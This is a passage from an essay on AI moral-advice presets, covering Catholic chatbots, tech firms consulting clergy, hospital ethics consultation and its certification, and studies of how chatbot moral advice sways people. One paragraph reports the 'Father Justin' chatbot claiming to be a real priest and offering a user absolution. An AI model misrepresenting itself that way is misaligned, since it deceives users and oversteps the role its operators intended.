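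The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview with Sanders, says that Longbeard is training models from scratch because fine-tuning hadn't worked for its purposes. That should give the company more control over the values it currently takes from Google and OpenAI. In a lecture quoted by New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, Sanders said Ephrem would also compare a secular model's answer with Catholic teaching and flag conflicts. In that role it would resemble the superego system, with a Catholic library in place of a creed constitution.

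The companion role is less consistent with Sanders's other statements. He prefers to think of Magisterium AI as a librarian, doesn't want it to sound like a priest, and told Shiner that false affection from AI is one of the main dangers facing the Church. It will be hard to keep a program as impersonal as a librarian if it gives someone a prayer for her particular troubles every evening.

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched "Father Justin", an animated character in a priest's collar that answered questions about Catholicism. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and offered one of them absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give in confession. Within days, Catholic Answers removed the collar and renamed the character "Justin".

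Justin then told a writer for The Lamp that he wasn't a priest and couldn't give a blessing. The writer replied that a layperson can perform a baptism, so Justin, now a layman, should be able to baptise him. Justin said he was "not a real man, but a virtual assistant". The obstacle is that Justin isn't a person. Catholic teaching allows almost anyone to baptise in an emergency, without training or office, but requires a person to do it.

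Pope Leo gave a similar reason in February 2026 when he told priests not to write homilies with AI. To give a homily "is to share faith", he said, and AI can't do that, according to Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026). A New Polity essay argues at length that teaching the faith means bearing witness to it, so somebody has to stand behind each statement. On this view, nobody stands behind a chatbot's answer, even when every word is correct, or behind Magisterium AI's message when it wishes a user peace.

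This objection applies more to treating the chatbot as a teacher than to using it to find a paragraph in an encyclical, which has the authority of the pope who wrote it. The essay also suggests that such a chatbot might suit Muslims, whose faith the essay treats as a matter of having the right text. The practice of asking for fatwas suggests otherwise, since a believer who asks for one follows a jurist rather than a book of rulings.

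### When AI companies consult the clergy

Companies that build general models have also gone to religious leaders for advice. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. That month, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah joined Pope Leo at the presentation of the pope's encyclical on AI. Olah said that AI raises some questions that no lab can answer and that religious traditions have considered for millennia. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to the Vatican and that Microsoft has its own religious outreach.

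Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that companies can get what they want this way. He told ABC News that they tend to treat religion as a rule book to extract moral principles from. Scholars have criticised that picture for decades, because believers live their religion through ritual, relationships and improvisation as well as doctrine. The picture fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam best, because their scriptures contain commandments. A model that learned ethics from extracted rules would therefore favour those three and distort traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

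Keane's objection applies even to the religions that seem to fit the picture. Islamic and Jewish law both contain many rules, but believers still turn to a person for guidance, partly because the rules don't settle which one applies to a given case.

Blending traditions causes a different problem, because the result can violate every tradition in the blend. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. Suppose a model has to plan one menu for three equal groups: observant Jews, who don't eat pork; Hindus who don't eat beef; and Latter-day Saints, who don't drink coffee. If it follows the majority on each item, it will serve pork, beef, and coffee, and every group will be served something it forbids. An average may be tolerable as a default for people who haven't made a choice, but it can't replace anyone's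 religion.

The companies still have good reason to consult religious groups. They will give their models values whether or not they ask anybody, and the people who write those values may not know which assumptions a Muslim or a Buddhist would question. Clergy also have long experience of moral advice going wrong. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians of several denominations and was impressed. Staff explained their models in plain language, and the guests then discussed questions including whether humans have souls and whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with chatbots.

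Sullivan's account is evidence that the meeting was serious, but she can't use it to show that the advice changed a model. Anthropic doesn't list the traditions it consulted, so a believer can't tell whether anyone spoke for her tradition. Even if someone did, a rabbi who gives his opinion at a company's office isn't ruling for the Jews who later use its product.

Consulting religious figures may also lend a company some of their standing. When the Vatican announced that Olah would appear beside the pope, critics complained that the Church was tacitly endorsing Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A public list of who advised the company, what they recommended and what it rejected would make the impression of endorsement less misleading.

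### What a text can carry

The woman who loaded a Sabbath constitution for her family weekend needs several things from religious authority, and software can supply some of them quite well. Her preset can contain the general rules, their sources and the reasons for them. It can also record how firmly her tradition holds each rule, which would have prevented the mistake about women deacons.

A new religious question first needs a ruling from a person. Many Orthodox authorities allow a lamp on a timer if someone sets it before the Sabbath, but it isn't obvious whether an AI agent that pays a deposit on Saturday morning is more like the timer or an employee sent out to work. A model can set out the arguments on both sides, perhaps better than most rabbis, but its conclusion isn't yet a ruling, just as a law student's excellent brief isn't a verdict. Once an authority the user accepts has decided,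 the preset can apply the decision as often as the user likes.

Questions about her own circumstances are different. An assistant that has read her messages for two years may have more information about her health than her rabbi does, but she controls much of that information. If she wants permission to eat on Yom Kippur, she can leave out last week's good test results, or start a new conversation and exaggerate her symptoms. She could mislead her rabbi too, but it is harder with someone who knows her doctor and saw her at the synagogue on Saturday. He can also ask her next month how she is, and he has to live with it if his advice was bad.

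Suppose a model matched her rabbi's rulings 98 percent of the time, had better access to the facts, and was available at any hour. By Raz's test it might well have authority over her, since she would follow Jewish law more successfully by obeying the model than by relying on her own judgment. By her tradition's standard, she still wouldn't have asked a rabbi. That may not matter to her if she only wants to know what the law requires, but if she thinks asking a rabbi is part of the observance, greater accuracy won't make the model an adequate substitute.

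A religious preset could allow for this by marking the questions that need a personal ruling and stopping when it reaches one. After speaking to her rabbi, she could enter his answer, its date and the circumstances he relied on. Her assistant would then apply the answer to her and ask again if those circumstances changed. If she later publishes her constitution for others to copy, it should not include that entry.

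## How clinical ethics consultants built a credential

Hospitals treat people of every religion and none, and many patients have no rabbi or priest to ask for a ruling. Most American hospitals therefore offer ethics consultation, a service for patients, relatives and staff who are unsure or disagree about a moral question in a patient's care. Since 2018, consultants have been able to earn a certificate by passing an examination. The law doesn't require the certificate, but it is probably the closest thing to a professional qualification in giving moral advice to strangers.

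### One case from request to chart note

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) publishes the standards for clinical ethics consultation. A review draft of the latest edition, *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, describes a terminally ill woman who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment. She is capable of making her own decisions, but her family presses her to continue, so she agrees to wait for a while. Suppose the treatment is dialysis, the family is her two sons, and a nurse calls the ethics service because she thinks the sons are wearing their mother down.

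Under ASBH's standards, a consultant first checks that the request belongs with the ethics service, since allegations of misconduct and legal questions go elsewhere. Then she works out what the ethical question is. If the nurse asks how to make the sons back off, the consultant might reframe this as who has the right to decide about the dialysis and whether the woman is waiting because she wants to. The consultant tells the woman and her attending physician about the request and invites them to take part. The physician may decline but can't stop the consultation.

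Next the consultant reads the medical record, confirms with the clinicians that the woman understands her situation, and talks to the people involved, preferably one at a time. The consultant may learn things the nurse didn't know, such as that the younger son believes everyone who stops dialysis dies in agony, or that the woman is willing to wait, but only until her sister arrives on Sunday. Because first accounts are often incomplete, ASBH tells consultants to decline most "curbside" requests (informal questions about a particular patient) and to answer the rest only in general terms.

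A meeting may help, though relatives can feel intimidated in a room full of staff. If the consultant holds one, she sets ground rules, gives everyone a turn and sums up each person's view.

She finishes by writing an advisory note in the patient's medical record. It states the question, the medical facts, what the patient and the others care about, the options she considered and whether each is ethically justifiable, who should decide, and what she recommends. Here she could list two acceptable options, stopping dialysis now or continuing until Sunday, and rule out continuing past Sunday just because the sons insist. She might recommend that the physician, with the woman's permission, explain to the sons how doctors control symptoms after dialysis stops, and that a nurse ask the woman every day, in private, whether she still wants to wait.

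### Guiding a choice without making it

ASBH calls this method ethics facilitation. The society endorsed it in its first set of competencies in 1998 and, according to *Core competencies for ethics consultations*, distinguished it from "pure" facilitation, in which a consultant would only help the parties agree. Agreement isn't enough because the wrong people may be agreeing. For example, the sons and the physician could agree at a meeting to continue dialysis and stop asking the woman about it.

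A consultant therefore has to rule out some options before helping people choose among the rest. If only one option is justifiable, she recommends it and explains what is wrong with the others. If several are, ASBH warns her to be careful about recommending just one, because the best choice depends on the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgment. If she privately thinks the woman should stop dialysis today, she may tell the sons why their mother's wishes matter, but she shouldn't press the mother to hurry. ASBH admits that there is a fine line between educating people and influencing them unduly.

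The limits on which options are acceptable come from law, hospital policy, professional codes and the bioethics literature, and in a religious hospital also from its doctrine. A woman who wants to be sterilised after a caesarean may therefore have that option at a secular hospital but not at the Catholic one across the street. Facilitation keeps the consultant's own verdict out of the choice among acceptable options, but someone still had to make a moral judgment about which ones are acceptable.

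If the parties never agree, the consultant asks who should decide, a question American norms usually settle. A capable patient may refuse any treatment but can't demand any treatment she likes. Giving the patient this authority is also a moral position, and some families who make such decisions together don't share it.

### Who gives the advice

*Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) described serious concerns that ethics consultation services operate with little oversight and that poor consultation might harm patients. Ellen Fox, a physician, led the first large national survey of ethics consultation in 1999 and 2000, and another in 2017 and 2018. Each time, her team drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals and questioned the person most involved in ethics at each one. In the second survey, 462 hospitals took part. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*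 (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of the two surveys.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Case consultations a year, national estimate | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median case consultations per service a year | 3 | 3 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Consultants who learned under formal, direct supervision | 41% | 40% |
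| Consultants who learned independently | 45% | 41% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate the service | 28% | 19% |

The small rise in advanced training could be due to chance. Physicians and nurses made up nearly half of the consultants in 2018, and philosophers less than 3 percent. The median hospital handled three cases a year, but the number varied widely with size. Hospitals with at least 500 beds typically handled 32. Those with fewer than 100 beds typically handled one, so their consultants had little chance to learn from experience.

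Practice didn't always follow the ASBH model. On average, services recommended a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50 percent, and made no recommendation in the rest. About 8 percent of services always recommended a single course, and 15 percent never did. Some of that variation reflects small caseloads, since a hospital with one case a year can only report 0 or 100 percent. A single recommendation may also have been right in many cases because only one option was acceptable.

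The survey relied on one informant per hospital, who was probably answering from memory. It also ended two months before the first certification examination, so it can't show whether the certificate has improved anything. American consultants aren't alone in lacking training. In a national survey of Israel's ethics committees, *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*, 55 percent of members had no ethics training.

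### From portfolios to an examination

ASBH's competency lists described what consultants should know and be able to do, but a hospital couldn't learn from them whether a particular consultant met the standard. In 2013 Eric Kodish, Joseph Fins and colleagues proposed a two-step assessment in which candidates would submit a portfolio of their work and then take an oral examination. *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020) mentions that participants submitted portfolios, which trained raters evaluated.

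A portfolio shows how someone handled real cases, which no written test can do. But each candidate's cases are different, and two raters may disagree about the same work. In *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues (2020) defended multiple-choice questions because, in their view, other formats make it hard to test everyone on the same content, grade answers reliably and keep the cost reasonable. They sit on the commission, created by ASBH, that runs the present credential, the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C).

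The first 138 candidates sat the examination in November 2018, according to Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination*. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) required 2021 candidates to have a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years, or about two hours a week, but set no minimum number of consultations. Antommaria and colleagues explain that the commission looked at who was already doing the work. In a workforce survey, most respondents had no degree beyond a bachelor's, and 58 percent handled ten or fewer formal consultations a year. There was also little evidence that consultants with more degrees or more cases gave better advice. Staff audit a random 10 percent of applications.

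Candidates have three hours to answer 110 questions, 10 of which don't count because the commission is trying them out. The scored questions cover four areas:

- assessment, such as identifying the ethical question and the interests of the people involved (32 percent)
- analysis, such as applying law and policy and weighing arguments for different options (28 percent)
- process, such as running meetings and writing notes (27 percent)
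- evaluation and quality improvement (13 percent)

To set the pass mark, a panel of experts estimates, for each question, the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly. If the estimates average 0.7, the pass mark is 70 of the 100 scored questions, before an adjustment for measurement error. Some versions of the test are slightly harder than others, so the testing company converts the results to a common scale on which 500 is a pass.

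ASBH doesn't appear to publish a pass rate. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* gives an early count of 225 applications and 209 certificates, but some applicants may not have taken the examination, so a pass rate can't be calculated from these figures. By June 2023, 779 people had earned the certificate, according to *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023). That is about 3 percent of the roughly 27,000 people who perform ethics consultations.

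The certificate lasts five years. Holders can renew it through continuing education or professional development without retaking the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. The latest testing round ran through November 2026, and Chaplaincy Innovation Lab's *Ethics Training* gives late December as the date for scores.

### What a multiple-choice test can show

Every correct answer on the examination needs support from a standard work in the field. The test can therefore establish whether a candidate knows that a capable patient may refuse dialysis, and whether she can recognise this principle in an unfamiliar case, but not whether the principle is right. The commission avoids the credentials problem by testing knowledge of accepted norms rather than knowledge of moral truth.

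After each round, experts review any question that strong candidates tended to get wrong. They may keep it, discard it or accept a second answer. This is a sensible way to find badly worded questions, but it could also remove a question on which a thoughtful minority is right.

The larger gap is in conduct, since someone can know that a consultant should speak to the quieter relative before a meeting and still be bad at getting that relative to talk. An essay from the Catholic Health Association argues that knowing the theory of process skills isn't enough, and that consultants need practice in managing differences in power and strong emotions, including their own. The commission says it would like better ways to test communication. Medical schools test it with actors playing patients, but Antommaria and colleagues report that raters using the existing tools for ethics consultants don't agree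 consistently enough.

A blog post from Baylor College of Medicine warns that inadequate ethicists may become certified, and that an administrator may take the certificate as proof that someone is a good ethicist. Antommaria and colleagues agree that certification doesn't assure expertise in any profession and isn't enough reason to hire someone. The 2021 handbook made a stronger claim, promising "a credible endorsement of a candidate's core knowledge and skills". The current web page, ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, makes the more defensible claim that the credential affirms "basic competence".

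### Fewer days of treatment

The best-known evidence that ethics consultation helps is a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. They enrolled 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals, in cases where a conflict over values had arisen or seemed imminent. Roughly half of the cases got an offer of ethics consultation, and the rest got usual care.

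About the same proportion of patients died in the consultation group as in the comparison group. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there. Nanavaty reports in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments Are Unlikely to Be Beneficial* that they also spent 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2 in the comparison group. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that at least 80 percent of the patients, relatives and staff interviewed afterwards found the consultations helpful.

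These results suggest that consultation changes what happens, but they don't show that it leads to the right decisions. For a patient who dies in hospital, a shorter stay means an earlier death. That may be a mercy for an unconscious man who had told his wife he never wanted a ventilator, but it would be a serious loss for a woman trying to stay alive until her daughter's plane lands. The trial's measure treats both cases the same, so a consultant who pressed every family to give up might score better than one who listened. The similar death rates suggest that consultation didn't cause the deaths of many people who would otherwise have gone home, but they don't show whether the patients who died sooner would have wanted that.

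Researchers in this field use the term "nonbeneficial treatment", which obscures how hard it is to decide in advance whether to treat a patient. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) defines it as life-sustaining treatment of patients who had been in intensive care for five days and didn't survive to leave hospital. Suppose 100 patients at day five each have a 30 percent chance of surviving with treatment, and 70 die. By this definition, treatment was nonbeneficial for those 70, although all 100 had the same reason to try it. In the paper's randomised trial, an ethicist stepped in without waiting for a request, but this did not significantly reduce nonbeneficial treatment.

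Other research is also inconclusive. In a Taiwanese trial, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, physicians could override the random assignment, which may have made the two groups less comparable. Jan Schildmann and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials for Cochrane in 2019 and found the evidence too uncertain to tell whether ethics consultation is effective. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a later review of reported outcomes, includes a study from Nashville in which 37 of the 88 evaluations came from ethicists assessing their own work.

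Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation* quotes Howard Brody, a physician and ethicist, as saying that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved". The comparison is a little unfair, because people agree less about what an ethics committee should do than about what a blood-pressure drug should do.

### Whether consultants agree

If two qualified consultants gave opposite advice about the same patient, the certificate would be much less useful to the patient, whichever of them was right. Surprisingly little research examines whether consultants agree. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a physician and an ethicist from the United States and another pair from Japan analysed the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. All four tried to build consensus, using an approach resembling facilitation. But the Americans wanted to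 contact the patient's grandson before accepting the daughter-in-law as the decision-maker, while the Japanese experts assumed that the decision was hers.

Four people are too few to represent two countries, and the difference may reflect law and custom more than judgment. But the case shows that people can follow the same method and still give the decision to different relatives. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would give 50 certified consultants the same 20 written cases and record which options each ruled out.

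### Two objections to certified ethicists

Some critics think the whole enterprise claims a moral expertise nobody has. *An Introduction*, an essay on the 2011 edition of the competencies, asks whose authority stands behind them and notes that only about 60 of ASBH's 1,600 members commented on the draft. It describes the ethics that secular consultants apply as simply the one that became dominant through law and public policy.

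Defenders can accept much of this. A consultant who knows what the law, the hospital and the profession allow can help a frightened family even if she has no special insight into right and wrong, just as a tax adviser can help a client without knowing whether the taxes are fair. This defense works as long as she claims no more than that. But accepted norms can be wrong. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90 percent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. An expert on the professional norms of the time would have advised the son with the sick mother to keep quiet.

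The other objection is that hospitals pay the ethics consultants who advise them. A consultant may hesitate to criticise a surgeon she has to work with next week. Hospitals may also have money at stake. *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* presents lower costs as a benefit, and a hospital that receives a fixed payment for a patient's stay keeps what it saves. The sons in the dialysis case might reasonably doubt that the consultant is impartial.

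The profession's answer relies on rules. Tarzian and Wocial's *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* presents a code under which consultants should manage conflicts of interest. Under ASBH's standards, patients and relatives can request a consultation, physicians cannot veto one, and the advice goes in a record that the patient can read. An outside consultant would be more independent but would know less about the ward and take longer to arrive.

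These are good rules, but Fox and colleagues found that hospitals applied some of them unevenly. In 2018, 55 percent of services required notifying the attending physician before a consultation, and only 25 percent required notifying the patient or whoever was deciding for the patient. Among the minority of hospitals that formally evaluated their service, 14 percent mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert, or fewer than 3 in 100 of all hospitals with an active service. The objection therefore applies more to how hospitals run these services than to the idea of having them.

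### What a preset's curator could copy

A curator could easily copy the practice of setting out a range of acceptable options. In the earlier example of the man whose mother had a bad scan, the ethicist's preset could list telling her tonight, asking how much she wants to know, and arranging for her doctor to tell her, and it could rule out saying that the scan was clear. The man would then choose among these options, since that choice depends on knowing his mother. The curator's moral views would still determine the list, so the preset should include the reason for excluding the lie.

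Written reasons would also work well in presets. A consultant's note records the facts she relied on, and a preset could do the same for each ruling. If a ruling assumes that the patient hasn't said what she wants to know, a son whose mother has already said "don't tell me" can see that it doesn't fit her case.

Whether advice stays non-binding depends partly on the software. A consultant leaves the decision to the patient, but a superego that blocks every violation of a level 5 constitution takes the decision away from the user, and an assistant that acts first and reports later gives the user no chance to decline. A curator who wanted to copy the hospital model would have the assistant show the user its advice before acting on any serious matter.

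Peer review might be easier for presets than for hospitals, because a model's answers are already written down. In 2016, Robert Pearlman and colleagues published a tool for judging the quality of ethics consultations from written records. Every few months, a curator could send 50 of a model's answers to an ethicist from a rival school of thought, with the users' consent and without their names, and publish her objections.

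The consultants' practice of finding out what the other people think doesn't carry over to presets. An assistant that uses a preset to advise one person is nearly always answering a curbside question. It can ask the son good questions about his mother, but if he leaves out that she has been asking the nurses about her scan, it can't learn this from them. It also can't do much about the imbalance between a healthy man with an adviser and a sick woman without one, since the son chose the preset and his mother may not know it exists.

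In *The VALUE Study*, an interview study of an Italian hospital's ethics service, staff who used the service wanted a consultant who understood clinical work and could communicate and mediate. A model may come to know as much about medicine as any consultant, but mediation requires the other side to take part. In a case like the son's, a preset could follow ASBH's rule for curbside questions by giving the general considerations, stating which facts the answer depends on, and telling him to ask his mother before he decides anything for her.

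## How people respond to moral advice from machines, experts and influencers

Unlike an ethics consultant advising a family, a preset's curator usually can't see how people take the advice, because a machine delivers it to people the curator never meets. Many people already take personal troubles to chatbots. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a Pew survey in which about 1 in 10 American adults, and 1 in 5 of those under 30, reported using them for emotional support or advice. In experiments since late 2022, psychologists have found that a chatbot's advice changes people's moral judgments, and distrusting the chatbot seems to offer little protection.

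### The same words from a philosopher or a chatbot

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave Americans a trolley problem along with one of its answers, which they attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. People's judgments shifted towards the advice under either label. When the problem was whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, the advice changed which side the majority took. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

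The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. These attentive participants may be easier or harder to sway than the rest. People also rarely have to decide what to do about a runaway trolley, so they may not hold their views on it very firmly.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary problems in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. (Ethan Landes also co-wrote the criticism of "authority machines".) In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online.

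In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice recommending either the altruistic option or the selfish one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, who has a doctorate in philosophy. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. The stated source made no significant difference to their answers. But participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, at 57.6 versus 51.1 on a 100-point scale. They also rated him as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

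The margin of error for the comparison between labels was about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect of the advice, so this study alone can't show that a chatbot persuades people as well as a philosopher does.

The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. In it, 490 people judged one of two dilemmas, about the laptop or a used car, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the same dilemma again with its advice in front of them. For about half of the participants, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be useless during the trial period. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. But both versions gave the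 same final advice on the dilemma, and the useless one was no less persuasive.

Judgments moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so part of this movement may come from people placing the slider differently the second time. The net movement in the table below is a better guide to how persuasive the advice was.

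The third study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons given for it. One group read the original advice. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded with a neutral restatement of the situation. The rest read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

| Condition | Advice | Average net shift |
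|---|---|---|
| Study 2, adviser had been useful | altruistic | 6 points more altruistic |
| Study 2, adviser had been useless | altruistic | 11 points more altruistic |
| Study 2, adviser had been useful | selfish | 18 points more selfish |
| Study 2, adviser had been useless | selfish | 18 points more selfish |
| Study 3, good reasons | selfish | about 10 points more selfish |
| Study 3, no reasons | selfish | 7 points more selfish |
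| Study 3, absurd reasons | selfish | 7 points more altruistic |

The rows for Study 2 follow from the paper's regression coefficients, and the figure for good reasons is an estimate from a pooled average.

Landes and colleagues conclude that participants mostly deferred, taking the recommendation itself as a reason to change their answer unless the advice was obviously nonsense. This is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The bare recommendation was padded with text that mentioned both prices, so participants still saw the main argument for selling online. The sample was also too small to rule out that good reasons added as much as 7 points.

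The size of these effects varied between studies. The same selfish advice from the same kind of adviser moved people about 18 points in one study and about 10 in the next. In the third study, people who read good reasons or no reasons for the advice moved from 25 to 17 on average, which is still on the altruistic side.

### Why trust and persuasion came apart

Landes and colleagues suggest that people ask only whether a piece of advice seems good enough. If nothing looks wrong with it, they follow it, much as someone might run computer code after a quick glance. On this account, people consider whether the adviser is trustworthy only when a researcher asks them to rate it. Even those ratings changed with the latest advice. A single sensible answer raised the useless chatbot's quality rating from −33 to about 1.

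Part of the gap may come from what the questions measure. Participants rated their trust in an adviser in general but used the slider to judge a single dilemma, and a person can consistently think an adviser unreliable and still accept one of his arguments. This would explain the first two studies without assuming that participants deferred to the adviser. The third study is the main evidence against this explanation, because people moved the slider nearly as far when the adviser gave no argument. Another possibility is that participants move the slider because the experiment seems to invite it and their answer has no consequences. Absurd reasons backfired, however, which shows that participants were at least reading the advice.

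*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. Some judgments, particularly those based on negative emotions, hardly changed.

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, describes four studies of life-and-death and everyday dilemmas, none of which found a meaningful difference between human and AI advisers. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it. Contrary advice also unsettled decisions people had already made. These results make the equivalence found in Landes's small first study more believable.

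People often deny being influenced. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants frequently questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none described following the robot blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these were their own accounts of their reasoning, and most of Krügel's participants were also sure that the advice had made no difference.

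*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 participants read identical advice from a human or an AI about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following it. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human. Participants also distrusted both human and AI advisers who recommended deliberately using one person's death to save others. This could be a problem for a utilitarian curator, however good the preset's arguments are.

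This suggests that a curator's reputation may strongly influence who adopts a preset but have much less effect on whether users then accept its answers. It also gives less reason to hope that written reasons will lead users to reflect rather than defer. The reasons could still help a user who returns to a ruling later, or a critic who examines the preset, but many users probably won't weigh them when deciding what to do.

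### Machine advice compared with an ethicist's

When researchers hide the source, people rate AI advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

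Earlier studies had similar results. In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people each read one advice-column question with answers from ChatGPT and the columnist, and they judged ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that paper, attributes the higher ratings to writing style.

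The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to treat such results cautiously. The comparison with a columnist measures only how convincing the advice is. It is also uneven, because a columnist has to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem, while a model can write only for the person who does. The models have improved greatly since these studies, so blind ratings would probably favour them more today.

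*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of how people choose an adviser. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column in his style. In a pilot study, people who didn't know the sources preferred the AI's advice in 57 percent of choices. A small panel of academics and clergy also leaned toward the AI's advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

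In the main study, 642 people each considered five of the dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather ask a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27 percent of cases. A second group read an answer from each, labelled by source, and picked the AI's in 47 percent of cases. A third group read the same answers without labels and picked the AI's in 54 percent.

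The rise from 27 to 47 percent may be partly an artefact, because the first group chose a source and the second chose the more useful text. The smaller gap between 47 and 54 percent cleanly measures how much the AI label reduces the advice's appeal. People apparently want a human name on moral advice, even though they like a machine's wording about as well. A preset endorsed by an ethicist offers both, so it may attract people who would never ask an ordinary chatbot for moral guidance. Whether that is good depends on how closely the model's answers follow the ethicist's views.

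### Choosing once and keeping the choice

In nearly all of these experiments, the researcher assigned the adviser and participants dealt with it for no more than an hour, whereas someone who uses a preset picks an adviser and may keep it for years. No published experiment seems to have followed people who made such a choice, so the best available evidence comes from other long-lasting choices.

People often keep the defaults they are given. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose to 86 percent, compared with 49 percent among employees hired in the year before the change, and most of the new members kept the contribution rate the company had picked. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 percent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in,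 and 82 percent remained donors when they had to opt out. If an AI company turned on a preset in its assistant by default, many users would probably never replace it.

Someone who goes looking for a preset has made a choice, so these figures don't apply directly. A better comparison is with people who chose once and could have revised their choice at any time. John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes followed American savers, many of them university staff, who decided how to divide their own retirement money. Over nine years, almost half made no active change. Software settings seem to get even less attention. In an informal survey, the usability consultant Jared Spool collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 percent had changed anything.

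Unlike someone with a pension, the user of a preset may see its results every day, so bad answers could prompt a change sooner than bad investments do. In Landes's second study, people who had received useless answers said they were less willing to follow the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some of them would presumably have stopped using it, but those who kept using it might have continued to be persuaded by it.

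Users who keep the same preset may also get different advice after a model update, because the new version could answer differently where the curator's text gives no guidance. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's answers to two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

Studies of subscriptions suggest a partial remedy. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney found that many more people cancel a subscription when their payment card is replaced, because they have to decide again whether they want it. A preset could prompt the same decision by lapsing after a year unless the user renews it, preferably after looking at some of its recent rulings.

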